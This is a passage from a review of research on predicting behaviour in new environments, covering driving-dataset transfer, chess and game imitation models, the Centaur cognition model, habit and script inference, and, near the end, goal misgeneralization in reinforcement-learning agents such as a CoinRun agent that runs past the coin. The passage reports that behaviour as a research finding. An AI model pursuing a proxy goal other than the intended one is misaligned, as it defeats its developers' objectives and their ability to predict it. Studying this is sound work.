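Researchers can reduce such problems by converting the datasets to a common format. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) did this for several driving datasets and tested networks on each one. The score is the distance in meters between the car's final position and the closest of six predicted final positions, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the network gave that path a low probability. The table gives the scores for MTR's six-second predictions, where lower is better.

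| Training data | Number of paths | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Each network does worse outside the dataset it was trained on, but how much worse varies widely. On nuScenes, the MTR network trained on Waymo's 1.8 million paths did almost as well as the one trained on nuScenes itself (an error of 3.10 against 2.86). The gap was even smaller for another network, Wayformer (3.12 against 3.06). On Argoverse 2, however, the Waymo-trained MTR did far worse than the MTR trained on Argoverse 2.

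The combined training data in the bottom row include paths from every dataset in the table, so that row's good scores don't come from a test on unfamiliar places. The varied data did help with rare maneuvers. On nuScenes, adding the other two datasets cut the score for right-hand U-turns from 8.13 to 2.98.

The variety of the training data also matters, separately from its quantity. Feng and colleagues trained a smaller network called AutoBot separately on 30,000 paths from each of the three datasets. It still did best across all three when trained on the Waymo paths, which have about twice the share of turns as the other two sets.

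Differences in how datasets are recorded could explain some of these losses but not all of them, because AutoBot also did worse in new cities when the researchers trained it on one city at a time within a single dataset, nuPlan. A network trained on Pittsburgh scored 2.4 there, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore. One trained on Singapore, where people drive on the left, scored 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh.

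More recent studies differ on how much a larger dataset helps. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three kinds of network on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo, then did the reverse. The smallest network transferred best. It represents each path as a polynomial, a smooth curve described by a few numbers, which prevents it from fitting every irregularity in the data. After training on about 200,000 Argoverse 2 cases, the best version of this network had an error of 1.16 meters on Argoverse 2 and 1.14 on Waymo. After training on about 472,000 Waymo cases, its error was 0.82 meters on Waymo and 1.46 on Argoverse 2.

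Yao and colleagues conclude that training on Waymo, the larger dataset, made the networks less robust. They suggest that their Waymo cases were too easy because the networks were given a longer history, which included some of the difficult maneuvers they would otherwise have had to predict. But Argoverse 2 seems to be harder for every network, so error would probably rise whenever a Waymo-trained network is tested on it. Comparing each network with the same network trained on the test dataset avoids this problem. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained network had 26% more error than the one trained on Argoverse 2 (1.46 against 1.16), while on Waymo, the Argoverse-trained network had 39% more than the one trained on Waymo (1.14 against 0.82). Training on the larger dataset therefore seems to transfer slightly better.

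*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 24 datasets of vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers trained a network on each dataset and tested it on all the others, giving 552 pairs. They also trained a model to summarize every scene as a list of numbers, and used it to measure how poorly each training dataset covered the test dataset. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the network's error. The difference in average speed alone had a correlation of 0.62.

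The distance depends on direction, since by this measure Waymo covers nuScenes well but nuScenes covers very little of Waymo. This matches the pattern in Feng and colleagues' results. The correlation may be lower among similar city datasets, because a high correlation is easier to get when the pairs include data as different as pedestrians and highway traffic. Still, the correlation supports the theoretical argument that a direct model's error depends on how well its training population covers the new cases, not on whether a place is labeled as new.

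Zong and colleagues tried to improve transfer by building a simple model of vehicle motion into their network. The model treats each vehicle as having two wheels, moving only in the direction it faces and turning by steering. The network also learns to rely less on map details that vary between cities. It was trained only on data from Pittsburgh and tested on nuScenes data from Boston and Singapore. The closest of its six predicted paths had an average error of 0.90 meters, compared with 1.04 for the best ordinary network. In a separate experiment, removing the vehicle model raised the network's error from 0.85 to 1.01 meters.

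The advantage nearly disappeared in the other main test. After training on Waymo data from six cities, the network with the vehicle model had an error of 0.72 meters on nuPlan, compared with 0.75 for the best ordinary network. The Waymo data had about 49,000 training scenes, which is not very different from the 35,000 from Pittsburgh. The most natural explanation is that a network learns much of what the vehicle model provides if it sees enough different roads, although the test data also differed.

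### What a planner would have to beat

Building in a polynomial or a model of steering can help a network in unfamiliar places, but neither represents what a driver wants, so these results don't show that assumptions about goals help. None of the five studies of transfer between driving datasets ran an inverse planner on its test data, so they can't settle whether larger networks now outperform planners. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's move from physics-based and planning-based methods to learned ones, but also finds that leading learned methods often still struggle in open-world settings.

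A planner might still predict more accurately than a network if the network's error grows enough in new scenes, and two sets of tests allow a rough comparison. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the planner's error on new exits was 1.5 times the network's error on the familiar exit, and its error on new maps was 2.9 times the network's error on the familiar map. A network whose error grew by less than these factors would have predicted more accurately than the planner. In Feng and colleagues' tests, MTR trained on Waymo had an error score 1.1 times the local network's on nuScenes and 1.7 times on Argoverse 2. After training on the much smaller nuScenes dataset, its error score was 2.2 times the local network's on Argoverse 2 and 3.5 times on Waymo.

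If these ratios are at all comparable, a planner like the one from 2021 would often beat a network trained on a small or uniform dataset, and would usually lose to one trained on the largest. But the studies use different scores and roads, and the planner had the advantage of being given each car's route. A better planner would change the comparison as much as a better network would. The move from Pittsburgh to Singapore would be a good test, because a planner that follows a map's lane directions needs no examples of people driving on the left.

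## Large records of human choices in games and experiments

The largest training set in Feng and colleagues' driving tests had about two million paths. Records of games and psychology experiments contain far more human decisions, so they show how well a direct behavior model can do with plenty of data. The rules and goal of a game are also known, so researchers can assume that a chess player wants to win and need to infer only how the player tries to do so.

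### Predicting chess moves

A chess engine plans with the right goal, but it predicts people's moves poorly. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often engines choose the move a person made in games on the website Lichess. Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, matched 33–41% of the moves. Leela, which combines search with a neural network trained by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead makes it play worse but doesn't make it play like a weaker person. The version that looked furthest ahead best predicted the moves of players at almost every level.

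The researchers' own model, Maia, uses behavior cloning. Its network is similar to Leela's but is trained on human games. It takes the position and each player's last six moves, and outputs the move a person is most likely to make, without searching ahead. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900 (the average rating on the site is 1525). The researchers list peak results for some of the versions, which correctly predicted between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves, each on players rated close to those in its training data. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes, which an engine built to find the best move is not designed to predict.

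Adding a tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5–10 percentage points. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that this depends on how far the search may depart from the imitation. Their search approximately finds the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − λ KL(τ ‖ π)

where τ is Maia's policy and Q(s, a) is the expected result of move a, estimated by looking ahead. If λ is very large, the KL penalty dominates and the prediction is simply Maia's. As λ shrinks, it approaches the move that the search rates highest.

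The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly. The last two columns show results for the best of five settings and for the setting that gave imitation the least weight. For Go, the researchers trained their own network on professional games.

| Players | Imitation alone | With search, best setting | With search, least weight on imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
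| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gain of 1.1 points for the strongest players is too large to be noise, since the standard errors are about 0.1, though the gain for the weakest could be partly noise. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences between moves. Consistent with this, the best setting for the strongest group gave more weight to the search. Accuracy also improved further in games with longer time limits, which give players more time to plan.

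The search helped even more when a version of Maia predicted the moves of players rated above those in its training data. This is the only case in these chess experiments where the predictor had to generalize beyond the players it had learned from, though the change was in the agent, not the environment. Looking ahead apparently shifts Maia's predictions in roughly the same direction as people's play shifts when they improve.

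If the data include players of every level, a network can instead take skill as an input. *Maia-2* (2024) gives a single network both players' ratings. This network predicted moves better than the 1100 and 1900 versions of the original Maia for almost every combination of ratings.

Search doesn't always improve prediction. In Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players move at the same time, Jacob and colleagues found that a search constrained to stay close to an imitation model predicted people's moves about as well as the imitation model alone, though it scored 1.4 times as high when playing. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders, so playing well is not enough to predict people in this game either.

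### What a planner missed in four-in-a-row

Unlike Stockfish, the model in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023) was designed to plan the way people do. It plays four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and the first to line up four wins. The model values a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row. It explores the most promising moves first and discards those that look bad. It also ignores some features at random, to imitate lapses of attention. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to people's games, and the results indicated that players plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

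Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, compared this planner with neural networks on 82.8 million moves from 10.9 million games played on a phone app. Both kinds of model predicted each move from the current board alone, using the same parameters for all players. The best network predicted 41.7% of moves correctly, compared with 34.9% for the planner. Its log loss was 1.87 per move and the planner's was 2.17, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.15 and 0.11 for the move actually played.

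Many of the planner's worst predictions were for moves that no model could have predicted, such as a player overlooking an immediate win. The researchers therefore looked for positions where the planner disagreed most with the network, and used these to find improvements:

- People often open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. Adding this bias helped slightly.
- The planner often ignored an opponent's immediate threat to win. It valued attacking moves elsewhere so highly that it discarded the defensive move before looking ahead. Giving threats more weight helped more.
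- People sometimes build or block rows that no longer have room for a fourth piece. Adding this tendency did not improve predictions of the test games any further.

The best revised planner lowered the log loss by 0.03, about a tenth of the 0.30 gap. The corner bias is a habit that the goal of winning doesn't explain, but ignoring threats was a fault in this particular planner. The gap therefore measures how much the planner missed, but not how much of people's behavior is unplanned.

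The test games were a random sample from the same app. Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the data, so the network usually had to predict moves in positions it had not seen before, but the board, rules and type of opponent never changed. The planner could search a larger board immediately, whereas the network would need a redesign before it could make any prediction there, because it has only 36 outputs, one for each square.

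Its assumptions about how people search might not carry over as easily. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares two models of how people think about games they have not played. One is based on the four-in-a-row planner and searches about five moves deep, a depth estimated from people with hours of practice. The other, which the researchers favor, looks fewer moves ahead and evaluates positions more simply. Someone new to a game may want to win as much as an expert does but plan quite differently, so an observer who assumes the same goal must also reconsider the model of how the person plans.

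### Centaur

Centaur extends imitation from single games to psychology experiments in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning, or further training, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They used Psych-101, a set of written transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, so Centaur can adapt to a person by reading their earlier choices, much like the meta-learned networks described above.

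The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialized cognitive models, most designed for one kind of task. The table shows the log loss per response.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

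Centaur predicted the behavior of new participants better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment. However, each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everyone, while psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from capturing individual differences that the cognitive models, fitted this way, could not.

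The new cover story described magic carpets instead of spaceships, but the task's transitions and rewards were unchanged. A learned policy should therefore carry over if the model can identify the task despite the new wording. The cognitive model in this test combined planning with habit-like learning, so the test is a rare direct comparison between a partial planner and a large imitation model. The imitation model did better, but the test gave planning little opportunity to help.

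Centaur beat the cognitive model on a new task structure, in which people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, but this is weak evidence of generalization. Psych-101 has similar tasks with two options and with more than three, so Centaur could interpolate. The cognitive model had been fitted to a task with two options, and its loss of 0.98 was not much better than the 1.10 from guessing at random among three.

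Logical reasoning was the largest departure from the training data, because Psych-101 contains no such experiments. Centaur improved on Llama, but it is unclear how good its predictions were. The questions were based on an American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions did too, guessing would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six other kinds of experiment that were not in the training data.

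### Is Centaur using the task?

A predictor can respond to a change in the environment only if it uses information about the environment. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could outperform cognitive models even without a description of the task. They argue that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat them.

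Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicts best. When they removed everything except the past choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the tasks. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", it beat them on all four. Its predictions were worse than with the original text, so it was using some of what they had removed. The misleading order is a doubtful test of prediction, because a good predictor should have disregarded it. The participants never received the order, and the transcript showed that they weren't always choosing J.

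Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, investigated the problem more broadly. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments. For eight of these models, they measured how much of the improvement over guessing remained:

(ln k − loss with parts removed) / (ln k − original loss)

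Here k is the number of possible responses, so ln k is the loss from guessing. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their improvement over guessing. When the researchers also replaced the details of stimuli and feedback with vague phrases such as "a shape", the figure fell to −12%, and with only past choices it was −26%. Past choices are therefore not enough to explain these models' accuracy in most experiments. The negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, which suggests that the altered transcripts disrupted their predictions as well as removing information. A model trained on past choices alone might do better, so the figures probably understate how much can be predicted from those choices.

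Oh and Gobet's results on new experiments are more relevant to transfer. Within Psych-101, size hardly mattered, and all 14 fine-tuned models did better than the best untuned model, which had a loss of 0.65. Oh and Gobet then tested the models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a larger dataset from Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). Only three of the 14 did better than the same untuned model, whose loss was 0.87. The eight models they compared most closely ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger ones clearly did better. Fine-tuning on 160 experiments helped much less reliably with new experiments than with new participants. There are no published cognitive models for Psych-201, so it is unknown whether a planner would have done better or worse.

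In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) compared Centaur with a specialized model on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a task outside Centaur's training data. In this test, people must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as by color, and notice when it changes. The specialized model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the task itself, it made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

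Namazova and colleagues also let Centaur choose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and swapped the reward rates after 50 trials. In some runs, Centaur never switched. A model that repeats the participant's last choice would predict a typical participant well, because it is wrong only when the participant switches, but it would never switch when making its own choices. Accurate predictions of single choices can hide an error that affects a whole sequence, as with the driving network that relied on the brake light.

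The two teams reached different conclusions about Centaur on another task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better option and found no humanlike effect of the number of choices left.

Other critics are more concerned with explanation. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) agree that prediction is not explanation, but also report that simple changes to experiments make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. This second objection concerns prediction, because an observer often needs to know how people will respond to a change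 nobody has tried.

### Planning as an addition to imitation

In chess, models trained to imitate people predict human moves far better than engines do. Adding search to these models raised their accuracy by about one percentage point at most for players like those in the training data. This suggests that a network trained on enough games already captures most of the predictable effects of planning in familiar conditions. The gain from search was largest for strong players, whose choices depend more on calculation.

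None of the game studies changed the rules, which would be the closest equivalent to putting a barrier in the rat's maze. Researchers could, for example, change how one chess piece moves and record people's first games. Maia would still predict moves suited to the old rules, whereas a search could use the new ones. Their predictions would then differ far more than in ordinary chess, and the experiment would show whether people replan as quickly as the search predicts.

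## Scripts and habits as an alternative to goals

People may not replan when a rule changes. Much of what they do follows a script, a fixed routine such as "walk along the wall and turn right at every corner". A script is a kind of direct behavior model, but an observer can infer one from a few actions and apply it in a new place, as with a goal. An observer who has inferred "patrol clockwise" can predict the person's path in any room with walls without knowing what the patrol is for.

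### A habit and a goal at a closed street

A habit is a script that an agent has learned by repeating a rewarded action. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) attributes habits to model-free learning, which does not use a model of the environment, so a habit can continue after the reason for it is gone. The paper describes an experiment by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, paired the food with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, while rats with extensive training continued. An observer who watched only the training would have seen both groups press the lever for food.

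A closed street can separate the two explanations in the same way. Suppose a commuter walks from her office to a train station. At a junction she can go straight on, which is fastest, turn left, which is slower, or turn right, which is slowest. She has gone straight on for 20 evenings. The table gives her most likely choice under three hypotheses after a change that she knows about.

| Change | Goal: reach the station quickly | Habit: go straight on | Script: go straight on, or left if a sign says "closed" |
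|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight | Straight | Straight |
| Street ahead closed | Left | Straight | Left |
| Streets ahead and left closed | Right | Straight | Left |
| Faster alley opens | Alley | Straight | Straight |
| She needs another station, to the right | Right | Straight | Straight |

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.8 for the goal and 0.2 for the habit, leaving out the third hypothesis. Under each hypothesis, the most likely route has a probability of 0.90 and the other two have 0.05 each. The 20 evenings leave the odds unchanged, because both hypotheses gave her choices the same probability. When the street ahead closes, the observer predicts that she will go left with probability 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.73, and straight on with probability 0.22. If she does go straight on, the probability of the habit rises from 0.2 to 0.82.

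That conclusion depends on her having read the sign. If she may have missed it, an inverse planner can explain the same walk by a false belief. The third hypothesis predicts the same detour as the goal does, so distinguishing them requires a second closure, a new alley or a different destination.

Repetition strengthens habits, so an observer who knows this should give the habit a higher prior after 20 evenings than after two. Equal priors raise the predicted probability that she walks toward the closed street from 0.22 to 0.48.

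### Do people expect habits in others?

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 264 participants saw a map on which someone repeatedly took the shorter of two routes between work and home. When a shortcut opened after two repetitions, 94% of participants predicted that the person would take it, compared with 86% after eight repetitions. Participants made some allowance for habit, but probably not enough. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available.

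Two further versions varied the number of days of commuting from 5 to 100. When the instructions mentioned habits, participants expected the old route more often as the number of days grew, up to a probability of about 0.5. The number of days had no significant effect when the instructions did not mention habits. So participants understood how habits form but did not reliably use this knowledge when predicting a route.

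Participants used habit more readily to predict how someone would turn a doorknob. A new employee knows that his office doorknob jams if he turns it counterclockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). Their average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise, but 41 if they turned counterclockwise, which leans slightly toward the mistake. In a version where he had the wrong habit, the average was 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated first. Participants also expected more mistakes if he was preoccupied with a meeting. These adjustments were in the right direction, since people rely more on habit when they are hurried or distracted. But because the employee is fictional, the experiments can't show whether the predictions were accurate.

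People often seem to interpret everyday behavior as scripted. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass surveyed 2,962 Americans about their interactions over the past week. On average, participants thought the other person had acted automatically in 44.5% of them, though answers clustered around 30% and 70%, so the average is not typical. In a second study, participants rated how automatic speakers in short videos seemed. They took under six seconds per clip and agreed closely with one another. Ullman and Bass argue that when someone acts from a script, there are no goals or beliefs to recover, so a theory that always infers them leaves out a large part of how people understand each other. Neither study checked whether the people being judged were actually acting automatically.

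### Writing an agent as a program

Jha and colleagues built an algorithm, ROTE, that infers scripts as computer code. It treats an agent as a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a limited number of modes and has rules for what to do in each mode and when to switch. A clockwise patrol needs four modes, one for each direction, and a rule to switch modes when the agent meets a wall.

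ROTE first shows a language model the agent's recent observations and actions and has it write 30 short Python programs that might explain them. It then weights each program λ by Bayes' rule:

P(λ | observations and actions) ∝ P(λ) × P(a₁ | o₁, λ) × … × P(aₙ | oₙ, λ)

Here oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i and aᵢ is what it did. The programs are supposed to be deterministic, but real agents are noisy, so an action that matches the program's output gets a probability of 1 − ε. The other actions share the remaining ε equally. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs on the current observation and takes a weighted vote.

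This is the same calculation as in inverse planning, with a program in place of a goal and a planner. Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A matching action then has a probability of 0.90 and any other action 0.02, so matching an action instead of missing it multiplies a program's weight by 45. If one program matches 19 of 20 actions and another matches 15, the first gains a factor of about four million over the second, and the prior P(λ) hardly matters.

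The prior matters a great deal when two programs fit the observed behavior equally well. "Walk along the wall and turn right at each corner" and "take nine steps, turn right, repeat" describe the same patrol in a ten-by-ten room but different patrols in a larger one. ROTE's prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. This tends to favor short programs, because each additional piece of text lowers the probability. Jha and colleagues found that shorter programs were associated with more accurate predictions, although their tests did not isolate length as the cause.

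People also care about which program produces a behavior. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught 598 participants a simple programming language and showed them pairs of programs steering a robot through the same maze. In some pairs, both programs performed equally well in that maze, but one could solve more of the other mazes. When participants were asked only which program was better, 62% of choices in both experiments favored the more general one. When a second group was asked which program solves more mazes, only 63% of choices were correct, so participants found it hard to work out from the code what a program would do elsewhere. An algorithm can avoid this difficulty by running the program.

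The second group also tended slightly to expect more from longer programs. When two programs were about equally general, only 44% of choices favored the shorter one. This tendency is the opposite of ROTE's assumption, though Bigelow and Ullman found that people preferred shorter programs when asked which was better.

### Ten scripts, ten players and a simulated household

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world called Construction, where an agent can move in four directions, stay put, or pick up and drop colored blocks. They wrote ten agents and recorded 100 episodes of 50 steps for each. Six patrol, each on a different route: clockwise, counterclockwise, left and right, up and down, in an L shape, or in a snaking path across the grid. A seventh walks from a green block to a blue one to a purple one, then starts again.

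The other three agents use A* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. One carries blue blocks to other blue blocks, another takes a green block to a corner, and the last visits the four corners while avoiding colored blocks. All three plan toward goals, although the researchers count them as scripted too. A program can contain a planner, so the difference between a script and a goal depends partly on what the language model writes. ROTE prompts the language model to write short programs that run quickly, which discourages it from including planners.

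To provide more natural behavior, ten people acted out each of the ten tasks for 30 steps, following a description without seeing the code. The third test used Partnr, a household simulator in which robots controlled by language models do chores such as clearing toys from a bedroom. The predictor had to choose a robot's next action from 19 high-level options, such as exploring a room or picking something up.

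The table gives the percentage of actions that the best version of each method predicted correctly. "Direct prompt" means asking a language model for the next action. AutoToM is an inverse planner that uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs.

| Agents and task | ROTE | Direct prompt | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52 | 34 | 20 | 17 |
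| Human players, several steps ahead | 33 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Household robots, next action | 54 | 33 | 5 | 5 |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behavior cloning in all three tests. Its lead over AutoToM is weak evidence against inverse planning in general, because AutoToM did no better than guessing on two of the tests. A planner with a hand-written list of goals, like the planners that did well on *AGENT* and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, would have been a stronger competitor. All the language models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, which may have hurt AutoToM more than ROTE.

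Another 25 people predicted the human players' next five actions after watching 20 steps. On average, ROTE was about as accurate as these predictors, even though the predictors had first seen three additional episodes of the same agent. ROTE did better on repetitive tasks, such as moving up until blocked and then down. The human predictors generally did better on tasks with a goal, such as moving pink blocks to a corner. But they also did better on the clockwise patrol, which is as scripted as any task in the set, so the presence of a goal does not explain the whole pattern.

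The researchers also checked whether ROTE was merely exploiting repetition. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with how often an agent repeated an action and 0.30 with how often it returned to an earlier state. They call both figures extremely low, but the 0.30 suggests that repetition helped somewhat.

### Moving a script to a new environment

The transfer test is the most relevant one for predicting behavior in new environments. ROTE inferred programs from 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior in one Construction environment, then reused those programs and their weights, without further inference, to predict the same agent's next ten actions in a different environment. It was less accurate than in the original environment but more accurate than behavior cloning, direct prompting and AutoToM (p < 0.001).

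Behavior cloning had the advantage here of having trained on about 900 other episodes of the same ten agents. But it had to interpret images of the grid, while ROTE received the positions of walls and blocks as data. The result therefore doesn't separate the benefit of writing behavior as code from the benefit of better input.

The choice of agents favored ROTE more clearly. The researchers wrote the agents as finite-state machines, and ROTE prompts the language model to look for finite-state machines. Inverse planners have had the same kind of advantage on benchmarks where every agent wants an object. A patrol is also particularly awkward for an inverse planner that considers only single places as goals, because a patrol is defined by the order in which the agent visits several places.

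Including human players doesn't remove this advantage, because they were acting out scripts on request. The researchers also did not test whether a program inferred from a person's play in one environment predicts that person's play in another. They reported no test like the closed street, where a script and a goal fit the same history but then predict different actions.

One variant tested on the household tasks imposed a strict script by making the language model describe a finite-state machine explicitly before turning it into code. With the model that ROTE normally uses, this lowered accuracy from 54% to 44%. Jha and colleagues conclude that rigid state machines suit such tasks poorly and suggest that inverse planning might suit them better. With another language model, however, the strict variant scored 51% and the looser one 44%, with standard errors of about 7 points each. The effect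 of strict structure may therefore depend on which model writes the code.

### Revising programs instead of only weighting them

More capable language models can recover much more complicated programs. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested how well twelve models could reconstruct 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker. Each model watched the hidden program play, wrote code to imitate it, and revised the code over five rounds. In held-out games, the distance between the imitation's actions and the hidden program's was 72% smaller for GPT-5's code than for a simple starter program, and 34% smaller for the weakest model's code.

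A method modeled on ROTE did worse than repeated revision. It wrote five programs after a single round of observation and used Bayesian weighting to select among them. For GPT-5, its average distance was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for revision (0 would be a perfect match). This does not count against Bayes' rule, because the method observed less and had only five programs to choose from, whereas ROTE normally has 30. Weighting can only find the best program on the list, so if all the programs are poor, the observer has to write a better one.

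GPT-5 inferred that a player in BattleSnake, a game in which snakes compete for food, rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves when two moves are equally good. This reconstruction combines a script with a goal, reaching food, that would carry over to a new board. The preference for vertical moves is a habit, like the liking for corners in four-in-a-row.

Different programs can still behave almost identically in the games that a model sees. Rahmani and colleagues therefore also let the models write opponents designed to prompt revealing moves, much as an observer might close a street to see what the commuter does. This reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15, but two weaker models barely improved. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, often submitted an opponent that stood still.

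## Predicting trained AI agents outside their training conditions

An agent trained by reinforcement learning acquires its goal through training, whereas researchers wrote the scripts that Jha and colleagues' algorithm had to recover. Developers choose a reward, and training adjusts a neural network until its behavior earns that reward in the training environments. An agent may earn the reward there by pursuing any of several goals, just as a rat that always finds food beside a lamp may be seeking the food or the lamp. Knowing the reward is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will pursue in other environments.

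Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end. An observer who assumed the agent was seeking the coin, and planned a path to it, would have predicted the agent's behavior poorly. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

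The goals "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both explain the agent's behavior in ordinary levels. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Someone who inferred the goal from those estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

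Such an experiment would be hard to run on a human driver, but an observer can test a trained agent thousands of times in specially designed environments, and may also know how it was trained. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under the strong assumptions that the observer sees everything relevant and that the agent maximizes its utility and generalizes perfectly to new environments.

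### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained 298 agents in random eight-by-eight mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and many then trained with another object in a second stage. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

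The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The objects combined four colors and six shapes, including a color and two shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue. This gave 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training did not require consistent preferences among these objects, because only one object in each training stage brought a reward.

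The researchers fitted a score for each object to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, using the Boltzmann rule to turn differences between scores into probabilities. The agent preferred the higher-scoring object in 89.7% of held-out pairs, against 50% expected by chance. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the rates at which the agent chose the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

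The result shows that the agents' preferences are largely consistent, but the observer had to watch each agent in the new environments to fit that agent's scores. Each object appears in 23 pairs, and the observer had typically seen about 17 of them before predicting the rest. A simple count of how often the agent chose each object would probably rank the objects in almost the same order as the fitted scores, so the test does not show that a goal model predicts better than such a count.

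### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that needs no observations of the agent it predicts. It works out the agent's preferences from a list of the objects used in its training. The method gives each color and shape a hidden number and combines these numbers into a value v for each object. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

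P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 represents reaching neither object before time runs out.

To find the hidden numbers, the method simulates a simplified version of the agent's training. All the numbers start at the same slightly negative value, and the method adjusts them in small steps to increase

p + τ h(p)

p is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(p) is the entropy of that probability, which is highest when p is one half. The entropy term keeps p below 1, to reflect that real agents sometimes fail. Without distractors, the simulated training settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's final value is 1.43, which corresponds to a p of 0.81.

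Training on one object also changes the values of others:

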